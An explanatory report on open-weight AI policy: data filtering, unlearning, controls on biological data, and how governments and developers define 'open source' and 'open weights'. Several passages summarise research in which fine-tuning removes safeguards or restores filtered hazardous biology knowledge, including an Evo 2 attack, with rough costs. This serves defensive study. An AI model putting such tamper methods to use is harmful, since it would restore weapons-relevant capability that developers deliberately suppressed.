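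Marcus's examples show that it is much easier to add knowledge to a model than to remove it. A developer who wants a legal assistant that never learned common law has no reliable way to make one from finished weights. "Unlearning" techniques are meant to remove knowledge, but according to the *International AI Safety Report* update, recent research reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Attackers usually want to add knowledge or restore what a safeguard suppressed, so their job is easier. Open-weight models are therefore fairly easy to tamper with, though a reader who took "can't be freely modified" at face value might conclude otherwise.

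Independent researchers have studied the safety of DeepSeek R1, so Marcus's claim that such models can't be used for "proper science" is also too strong. And regulators don't need a company to publish its data if the law lets them inspect it privately, which is clearly better for text about bioweapons.

### Filtering hazardous text before training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a subject by removing the relevant text before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a second program in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the term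 list alone would have removed.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one type of question about biology relevant to weapons. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

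The experiment has several limits:

- The models were weak even for their size, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.
- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt, for example by giving it a scientific paper. A further safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a topic, prevented this, but no defence survived fine-tuning and supplied documents together.
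- Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge and much less well for general tendencies such as toxic language.

A newer method, tested by Rathi and Radford (2026) in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

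In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and ran some training updates in reverse, adjusting the weights to increase the error on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

These are large multiples of small numbers. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning attack of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* costs about 50 dollars in chip time. Twenty times that is still only 1,000 dollars. (This is only a rough comparison, since the two experiments used different models and subjects.)

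The 50-dollar cost applies only if the attacker already has suitable text, and getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on a ready-made research collection, part of a set of data and tests that cost over 200,000 dollars to produce. They think a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and a dangerous one might be even harder to assemble. If so, a developer who published the removed documents would give away the most expensive part of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but not the removed documents.

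Withholding the documents that a developer filtered out of its training data may not stop outsiders from finding them. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the filtering programs and a full account of where the training data came from, though not the documents that were filtered out. With both, an outsider could run the filter over the same sources and keep what it rejects. This hardly matters for ordinary web pages, most of which are harmless, but it would matter for a specialist collection. Auditors mainly need to see the text that the developer kept, to check that the filter worked. A few vetted reviewers could examine the rest.

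### Biological data

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. They help scientists design medicines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. They are usually open-weight and much smaller than the leading language models, so computing power is less of a barrier and the data matters more.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with the widely used ESM-2 design, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of chip time and about 0.4% as many tokens as the original training. The tests measured how well the models made predictions about viruses, not whether they could be used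 to cause harm.

An attacker may not need data on the exact virus. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on some of these viruses but left out one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 chip, the model predicted the missing species' DNA about as well as the kind of DNA it had originally trained on.

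In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that pathogen data should be controlled because computing power and code are easy to get, while laboratory data on pathogens takes money and expertise to produce. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect complex organisms, which would require managed access. Level 4 includes experimental results that link changes in a potential pandemic virus to faster spread, worse disease or escape from immunity. To use these results, researchers would need to be screened in advance and would send their code to a secure facility instead of downloading the data.

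The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and an independent US board would write the rules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mentions a similar scheme as a complement to testing models and controlling access to them.

Bloomfield and colleagues think that data controls could make it safer to publish biological models, because attackers would lack the data to fine-tune them. Work by Maiwald and colleagues gives this some support, since their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to make good predictions about it. But the attack Maiwald and colleagues carried out used sequences that are already public, which rules about new data can't restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that experimental results are more dangerous than sequences alone. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences to predict how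 well viruses will do, and that their data-control levels would need revision if this approach works well enough.

Their plan also depends on controlling weights. The secure facility would not let researchers take home the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, because they would be taking most of what the models had learned from that data.

### Training methods

Published training methods can carry risk too, because some make new models cheaper to build and also improve models that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a small number of examples and giving it more time to reason can raise its performance well above what its developer reported. A developer might therefore test a model, correctly judge it safe to publish, and find a year later that somebody else's technique has made it dangerous.

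Keeping one company's code private may only delay the spread of a method, because open and closed developers routinely adopt each other's techniques. This weakens the case for secrecy. Defenders also need published methods. *Deep Ignorance* published its filtering method, so others can check it and improve on it. The case for withholding is strongest for a technique that makes dangerous models much cheaper and does little for safety.

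### When to look at something other than weights

Safety analysis should focus on weights when a general-purpose model, such as Kimi K3, is expensive to train and its training data is mostly public text. But you can't tell much about how dangerous a model is from the label "open-weight" alone. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others. Applying the same rule to all open-weight models would burden the developers of tiny ones for no benefit, so rules should depend on what a model can do, including after fine-tuning.

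Hosting is the better focus for users who can't run a large model themselves, because the cloud companies they rely on can still monitor them.

For specialised biological models, it makes more sense to start safety analysis with the data than with the weights. A small protein model may be cheap to retrain, so withholding its weights achieves little if anyone can download the dangerous data. New laboratory results could also make many existing models more dangerous at once.

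## How governments write the terms into policy

A rule about open models can depend on whether the public can get the weights, what the licence permits, or which components the developer has published. American officials have mostly used availability, because they were writing about risk. The European Union's lawmakers used the licence, because they wanted to spare some developers paperwork in return for openness. In 2026 members of Congress added the developer's nationality as a test, which is unrelated to openness.

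### "Widely available" weights in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 deals with "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are "widely available". The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed, or could easily be modified to pose, a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping people design biological weapons. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

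The order gives one example of "widely available" weights, those "publicly posted on the Internet", but does not define the term. Neither the licence nor the release of training data or code matters, so Llama 2 and Mixtral had the same status under the order despite their different licences.

Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits of publishing weights, but it placed no duty on developers who published them. A separate, stricter section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how the companies were protecting them.

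President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, uses the term "covered frontier models" instead. It expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but doesn't require developers to get a licence or clear a model in advance.

### Why the NTIA studied weights

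The Commerce Department gave the job to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. The report counts weights as widely available if the public can download them "from the Internet or through other mechanisms". It names Meta among the developers that had released such models, so Meta's restrictive licence did not disqualify its models. NTIA called models with widely available weights "open foundation models" for short.

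NTIA recognised that developers can also publish data, code and documentation, but it focused on weights because releasing them lets people customise and run a model beyond its developer's control. Its example was Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA noted that licences restricting use can be hard to enforce.

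In a public comment, the code-hosting company GitHub questioned the word "widely". It pointed out that most files posted online stay obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only when platforms help people find it. This is true for casual users, but a determined attacker will search for it. NTIA thought a model's size mattered too, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well a takedown request works.

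The order's threshold of tens of billions of parameters already excluded some capable models. NTIA observed that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only Llama 2 met the threshold. Some biological design tools also fell below it, with only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA suggested weighing other factors, including the computing power used in training, data quality and test results.

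### NTIA's advice to monitor

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, or to rule out restrictions later. It considered marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. Researchers had mostly studied models that were already public, and could infer little from them about models not yet released.

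NTIA recommended that the government track a list of specific risks. For each one, officials would choose a warning sign, a threshold and a possible response in advance, and they would consider acting if the sign crossed the threshold. The strongest response would be to keep a model from the public. A milder one would let developers offer a model as a hosted service but not publish its weights. The government could also require sites that distribute models to remove restricted weights. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before any of these restrictions, and it said that other measures, such as controls on the physical materials for a weapon, might work better in some cases.

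The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because nobody can withdraw the ability once an open-weight model has it. Recent estimates of the gap, from Epoch AI and the AI Security Institute, range from about three to seven months, while NTIA's study took nine months. A government that waited for a warning before starting a similar study would probably finish after the weights were public, so the thresholds and legal powers need to exist beforehand. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and it did not examine in detail which laws would permit restrictions.

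The report was not binding, and the order that called for it was revoked six months later, though the government has continued some of the monitoring. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) to be the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks.

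### "Published" weights and the 2025 export rule

American export law uses a different term, "published", for information that is generally available to the public. Companies need a licence to send some sensitive technology abroad, but the rules exclude published information, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. A company's confidential test results would not usually qualify as published.

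In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined the new control with restrictions on advanced chips. Companies needed permission to send the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to most countries. This requirement excluded published weights, so it applied only to closed models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in guarding weights when the public can download better ones.

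Oddly, the exclusion meant that a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in a restricted country, but not to post them for the whole world. The exclusion is easier to defend for models that are already public, because nobody can control the export of a file that has already spread worldwide. For unreleased models, the government chose not to restrict publication because it judged that open weights did more good than harm.

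The control never took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the control on weights among the withdrawn rule's measures.

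The department took another route in June 2026, when it wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

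The government could get this result only because the models were closed. Anthropic still held the weights and could turn off the service. If it had published the weights, a letter to the company would not have stopped people with copies from using them. Khawam concludes that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain.

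### The AI Action Plan names both

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It describes both kinds of model as ones that developers make freely available "for anyone in the world to download and modify". The section does not define the difference between the two terms or set any condition about licences or training data.

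The plan supports such models because start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, businesses can use them without sending sensitive data to another company, and academic researchers need access to weights for their experiments. It leaves each developer to decide whether to release a model openly, and recommends better access to computing power for start-ups and universities. It also recommends that the NTIA, which had reported on the risks of open weights a year earlier, help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

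Grouping the two terms together does no harm in the plan, because no company gains or loses a legal right by falling under one rather than the other. It would cause problems in a subsidy or an exemption, where an official would have to decide whether "freely" means free of charge or free of restrictions. The plan's wording supports either reading.

### Chinese models and the proposals of 2026

The administration mainly favored American open models. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support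 open-weight AI ban* reported that the administration had weighed measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, which it suspected of copying American models through distillation.

The Entity List would be a poor way to keep Chinese models out of the United States. It restricts exports to a listed firm, but does not in itself stop Americans from downloading the firm's weights. Zhipu is already on the list, and the public can still download its models. Listing Moonshot might make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but Kimi K3 would remain available to download.

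Members of Congress have concentrated on what the government itself buys. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals:

- **The China FIREWALL Act** (H.R. 10670), which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover software built on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
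- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027** would have the Defense Department prohibit models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and several other named companies. It extends to "derivative models", which take a substantial part of their weights or training outputs from a restricted model.

Both proposals would apply to closed Chinese models as much as to open ones. But the drafters had to cover more than the original developers because open weights let an American company fine-tune a Chinese model and sell the result under its own name. To apply the rule, a buyer would need to know every model a product was derived from. That history can be complicated, as with the versions of DeepSeek R1 that began as Meta's Llama.

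The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill backed by supporters of American open models, would direct the Commerce Department to help businesses adopt American models and to assess the risks of foreign ones. The bill's title uses "open-source", but the summary from its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), refers to "open AI models". The summary describes "qualified open models" as those that US persons develop and make available, and does not mention a licence test. If the bill ever provided funding, a company whose model had a restrictive licence would have good reason to argue that the model qualified.

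None of this had become law by mid-October 2026. Zhou found no Entity List action over distillation and no general ban on commercial use. Evans's bill had passed a House subcommittee on 1 September but still had to go before the full committee. The defence bill was further along. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, but the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

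On 20 November the Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report after examining why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, use Chinese models. The select committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says they also considered whether American companies have an affordable open-weight alternative. The report's recommendations include building such an alternative, finding out which models are in use and sharing information about threats.

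The House Homeland Security Committee compares American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models with their earlier use of Huawei's network equipment. American officials warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is reasonable for companies that build their products around one model. It is weaker as an argument about security, because a model running on an American company's own computers need not send anything to China. The committee is concerned that such a model may still reflect its developer's priorities or have flaws that ordinary tests miss.

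The committee also argues that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model is comparable to Mythos Preview, a closed model from five months earlier, at building attacks. A five-month gap is within the range of four to seven months that the AI Security Institute had measured in July, so the finding differs less from earlier results than the committee suggests.

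### The European exemption for a "free and open-source licence"

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers, roughly the companies that put such models on the European market, must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other companies the information they need to use the model properly. Article 53 exempts a provider from both duties if it meets two conditions:

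1. The licence is "free and open-source" and allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model.
2. The parameters, including the weights, are public, along with information about the model's architecture and its use.

A provider outside the EU that meets the conditions is also excused from appointing a representative there.

The Act requires much less than the Open Source Initiative does. A provider can keep its training data and training code private and still qualify, so gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 meet the Act's openness requirements even though neither is open source AI by the Initiative's definition. The European category is close to "Open Weights AI" in the vocabulary that the G7 ministers adopted in 2026. A company can therefore truthfully call its model "open source under the AI Act" without releasing the data or code used to train it.

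The Act requires every provider, whatever its model's licence, to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of its training content. The preamble explains that releasing a model openly doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data. Authorities can do without a separate technical file when the weights are public, but they can't tell from the weights whose books a company used for training.

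### Which licences qualify

The Act doesn't list acceptable licences. The European Commission addressed the exemption in guidelines published in July 2025. The law firm Freshfields describes them as non-binding in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that relies on a more generous reading risks a dispute.

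Under the guidelines, a provider loses the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, adds restrictions once a user reaches a certain size, or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to keep the same terms when they pass the model on.

Unlike the 1998 Open Source Definition, the guidelines let a licensor include reasonable, proportionate terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. BLOOM's licence forbids a list of harmful uses, so the model is only Weights Available AI in the G7's terms. In the EU, the licence might still count as a "free and open-source licence", depending on whether each prohibition is proportionate.

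The Commission also does not accept a release as free if people have to buy support to get the model, or if businesses have to pay for a model that academics get for free. A provider may still sell optional services alongside a model that anyone can download and use without them.

### The limit for systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to do harm on a large scale, whatever its licence. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the provider can try to show otherwise. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

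A common rule of thumb puts the calculations in pre-training at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the smaller predecessor of Kimi K3, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, and even a standard open source licence would not exempt it.

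OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold. Training it took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a common training format. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, which is typical, training used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of the threshold.

Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for new models, and have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine them from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments in the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the wording of the open-source exemption.

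### China's "open source"

Chinese policy uses a broad term. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan's passage on open models uses *kaiyuan*, the ordinary Chinese translation of "open source", for an ecosystem of models, tools and datasets. Chinese also has a phrase for open weights, *kaifang quanzhong*, but the passage doesn't use it or set criteria for licences.

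The plan promotes openness but attaches no legal rights to it. For instance, it encourages universities to count students' open source contributions towards their degrees. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the State Council's call for open source AI with "international influence" as evidence of a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The committee calls the resulting models "open-weight", which is more accurate because most are released without their training data. The State Council's use of "open source" isn't evidence that Beijing has asked companies to publish that data.

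### A licence that caps commercial users

These wordings treat Llama 4 differently. Anyone can find its weights online, but Meta's licence requires companies to ask for permission if they had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The table compares only the wording on openness and origin, not each rule's threshold for size or capability.

| Document | Term | Does Llama 4 fit? | Consequence |
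|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the NTIA report | "Widely available" weights | Yes | The government studies the risk and may later restrict similar releases |
| Export rule of January 2025 | "Published" | Probably | Exporting the weights needs no licence |
| AI Action Plan | "Open-source and open-weight" | Yes | General encouragement |
| AI Act | "Free and open-source licence" | No | Meta has to prepare the documentation |
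| Section 1651 | Models from named Chinese companies, and their derivatives | No, unless someone has retrained it on a restricted model's answers | The Defense Department may use it |

The export rule's exclusion for published information probably covers Meta's weights, but the regulations describe such information as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Meta's licence restricts what the largest companies may do, including passing the model on, and a lawyer could argue that this is a restriction on dissemination. The better view is that weights on a public website are published, because the exclusion is meant to avoid controlling what everyone already has.

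Only the European rule treats the 700-million-user cap in Llama's licence as decisive. With an exact rule about thresholds, the Commission doesn't have to decide how many excluded companies are too many. The rule may seem harsh, since very few companies have that many users and the licence leaves almost everyone else free to build on Llama, but Meta may still offer the model in Europe and only has to do the paperwork that providers of closed models do.

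The difference in terms is useful because the two kinds of rule can fail in opposite ways. Suppose Congress required safety tests before the release of any powerful model under an open source licence. A developer could easily avoid the tests by adding a clause that restricts companies with 700 million users, since the licence would then no longer be open source. The clause would not stop a criminal from using the model. A rule about misuse therefore has to cover every downloadable model. If it used the G7's labels, it would have to name all four, including Weights Available AI.

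If the EU gave its exemption to any model with widely available weights, a company could publish a model for research only, forbid all European businesses to use it, and still be excused from the paperwork. Lawmakers would have given up some oversight without getting what they wanted, which was models that others can freely build on.

The European exemption makes more sense as an incentive for open licensing than as a transparency measure. If public weights make the technical file unnecessary, a licence's cap on large companies should not affect who must write one, because researchers can inspect Llama 4 as easily as gpt-oss. The Act's preamble also supports the incentive reading, since it says that openly licensed software and models can contribute to research and innovation. The licence matters for that purpose, though a cap that affects a handful of companies matters much less than a ban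 on commercial use.

The Act uses a model's licence, rather than a single term, to decide whether its developer gets relief. Models with systemic risk don't get this relief under any licence, so their developers can't avoid the safety duties by choosing Apache 2.0 or a stricter licence.

Caps may soon affect more models. The House committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but it still calls the models "open-weight". In Europe, a developer that adopted such a licence would lose the exemption for that model. Kimi K2's older licence is harder to classify because it only requires very large businesses to display the model's name. The Commission allows credit requirements but rejects restrictions based on a user's size, and this clause is arguably both.

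## How developers describe their releases

A licence clause about very large businesses can disqualify a developer from the European exemption, but the developer can still advertise the model as open source. Companies have used different terms for releases with nearly the same contents. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all published weights without the full data and code behind them, and between them have called these releases "open source", "open-weight" and "open models". The terms don't reliably match the licences either. Meta called Llama 2 "open source" under a licence that restricts use, and later used "open-weight" for Muse Glimmer, which it released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

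### Meta's vocabulary from 2023 to 2026

Meta introduced Llama 2 in July 2023 as the next generation of its "open source large language model". Within days, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the wider access but said Meta had created the misunderstanding that the model was open source, because the licence excludes some users and uses.

Two months later, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee. In a comment on jacobhaimes (2024), *"Open Source AI" is a lie, but it doesn't have to be*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds quotes LeCun as saying under oath that "the Llama system was not made open-source". Hatfield-Dodds contrasts this with posts from January 2024 in which LeCun called Llama open source, and concludes that LeCun knew the label was wrong.

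LeCun's seven words don't show which Llama he meant. Senator Hawley's office complained in a June 2023 letter to Meta that the full first Llama model had appeared on BitTorrent within days, "without monitoring or oversight". If LeCun was answering a question about that leak, he could truthfully have said that Meta never made the first Llama open source. If he meant Llama 2, he was contradicting Meta's own announcement. The quotation is therefore weak evidence that Meta knew its label was wrong. NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* reports that he also argued for the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models". The comma suggests that "open source" describes only the code, but this is weak evidence too.

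Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open-source AI in a July 2024 essay that accompanied Llama 3.1, and compared Llama's prospects with those of Linux. He wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Llama 3.1's licence, however, restricted how the model could be used. A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

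In 2026 Meta kept its new flagship model, Muse Spark, closed. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that the company might "open-source" later versions. Zuckerberg then announced a return to the earlier policy. He wrote that Meta was "strongly supportive of open source, including open source AI models", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

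The first result was Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. Meta and Zuckerberg used several terms for it and for models like it:

- Meta's announcement, which Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* quotes, said the company was "open sourcing the model weights under a permissive Apache 2.0 license".
- Meta also described the model as open-weight, according to Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* (2026). Marcus credits Zuckerberg with using the correct term in his own post about the release.
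- Zuckerberg published a long essay on superintelligence alongside the model. The passage on openness in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* uses "open source" eight times and "open-weight" never.

Marcus calls this a bait and switch because Zuckerberg had been praising open source a few weeks before he released something else. The accusation fits the essay better than the announcement, because "open sourcing the model weights" tells readers which component they are getting, and Apache 2.0 is an open source licence. The Open Source Initiative would still object that the training code and data information are missing, but a reader of Meta's sentence would know roughly what to expect, which wasn't true of the Llama 2 announcement.

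Meta described Muse Glimmer in more modest language than it had used for Llama, although it released the model on more permissive terms than any Llama. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed its "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*).

Meta calls both Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open "open-weight", but their licences differ. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0. Muse Spark Open, released later, in October, uses Meta's own Muse Model License, which Meta says has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. Muse Glimmer fits the G7's Open Weights AI label, while Muse Spark Open fits only the Weights Available AI label. A customer who has learned from Muse Glimmer that "open-weight" means Apache 2.0 could easily misjudge what the larger model's licence allows.

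Meta's engineers used the term "open source" less carefully than its press office did. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming library, uses the accurate term in its title but a few lines later calls the model "a top open source choice for safety".

### What Meta published with the Muse models

The Muse Glimmer release consists of the main model, an encoder that turns images into numbers, and a small "drafter" model that speeds up text generation by proposing text for the main model to check. Meta published them in full-precision and compressed versions. Outside projects such as llama.cpp supplied much of the code for running them.

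Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model's documentation, describes the training data in one sentence. It lists three sources: publicly available data, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products and services. It adds that outside vendors and Meta's staff curated the material, but it names no dataset. Nobody could build a substantially equivalent system from this description, so the model fails the Open Source Initiative's test whether or not its training code is available.

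Meta had another reason to keep the data private. Constellation Research reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer through distillation, using the outputs of Muse Spark. Publishing all the training data would have given competitors a collection of answers from Muse Spark, which was closed at the time.

The October release came with more code. PyTorch describes programs that speed up Muse Spark Open's calculations on several makes of chip, and support for the model in TorchTitan, a training tool that people can use to fine-tune it. These are not the code and settings Meta used to make the model.

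The downloadable weights also differ from those behind Meta's own service. Zuckerberg had promised in August to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. According to PyTorch, the downloadable version received additional safety training because people may run it without the hosted version's filters. The extra training is sensible, but researchers who test the download aren't testing quite the same model that Meta's customers use.

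### OpenAI, Google and Mistral

OpenAI used the narrower term "open-weight" for gpt-oss from the start, in both its announcement and model card of August 2025. It released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence. The older term appears only in the name, as "oss" usually stands for "open source software". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken more loosely in January 2025, when he told Reddit users that the company needed a different "open source strategy".

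Google launched Gemma in February 2024 as a family of "open models" and, unusually, explained why it used that term. It argued on its open source blog that existing open source concepts don't always apply directly to AI systems, and that it is unclear how open source licences should work for them. It also warned that the terms of an "open model" may not amount to an open source licence.

This was more candid than Meta's approach, and the first half of the argument is sound, as the long dispute over training data shows. But the argument doesn't explain Gemma's list of prohibited uses. Mistral had released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0 two months earlier, so uncertainty about licences hadn't stopped a much smaller company from using an open-source one. Google's label is also the least informative of the three, because it indicates neither the components released nor the licence terms,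 the minimum that the G7 ministers later asked for.

Mistral announced Mixtral in December 2023 as a model "with open weights" and stated the licence in the next sentence, which is close to what the ministers would recommend. But jacobhaimes criticises Mistral, along with Meta, for calling its models open source elsewhere while keeping its data secret.

Mistral's licences also vary from one release to the next, so a company's usual vocabulary is a poor guide to any one of its models. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, notes that several developers publish a permissive model and a restricted one in the same family on the same day. Businesses can't commercially supply models covered by Mistral's non-commercial licence, while IntuitionLabs lists Mistral 3 among the models with an unmodified open source licence.

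### Chinese developers, and claims of fuller openness

DeepSeek introduced R1 in January 2025 as a "fully open-source model". The word "fully" was too strong, because DeepSeek did not release the training data or most of the training code. But DeepSeek had better grounds than Meta for calling its model open source, because it gave users broader permissions. R1's weights have the MIT licence, and DeepSeek told users that they could distil the model freely, which Llama 2's licence did not allow.

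In July 2025, Moonshot also called Kimi K2 "open-source", although its licence was a borderline case. Another Chinese company had used the same term for a release under a standard open source licence.

Developers who publish more than weights have needed stronger terms, because others were already using "open source" for releases that included less. Ai2 introduced the first OLMo in February 2024 as a "truly open" language model and published the weights, data and code. Nvidia instead lists the components, describing Nemotron as "open weights, training data, and recipes". Marcus quotes this description and accepts the family as truly open source, which is slightly generous because Nvidia has published the data and methods for only some versions. But a list is harder to misread than a single adjective, and anyone can check it against the released files.

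IntuitionLabs reports that one recent version, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, is released under OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation developed the OpenMDW licence to cover a model's weights, code and data together, which would address the problem Google raised.

| Developer and model | Date | Developer's words | Components released | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | "open source" | Weights, deployment code | Meta's own, restricts use |
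| Mistral, Mixtral | December 2023 | "open weights" | Weights, but no training data or training code | Apache 2.0 |
| Ai2, OLMo | February 2024 | "truly open" | Weights, data, training and deployment code | Apache 2.0 |
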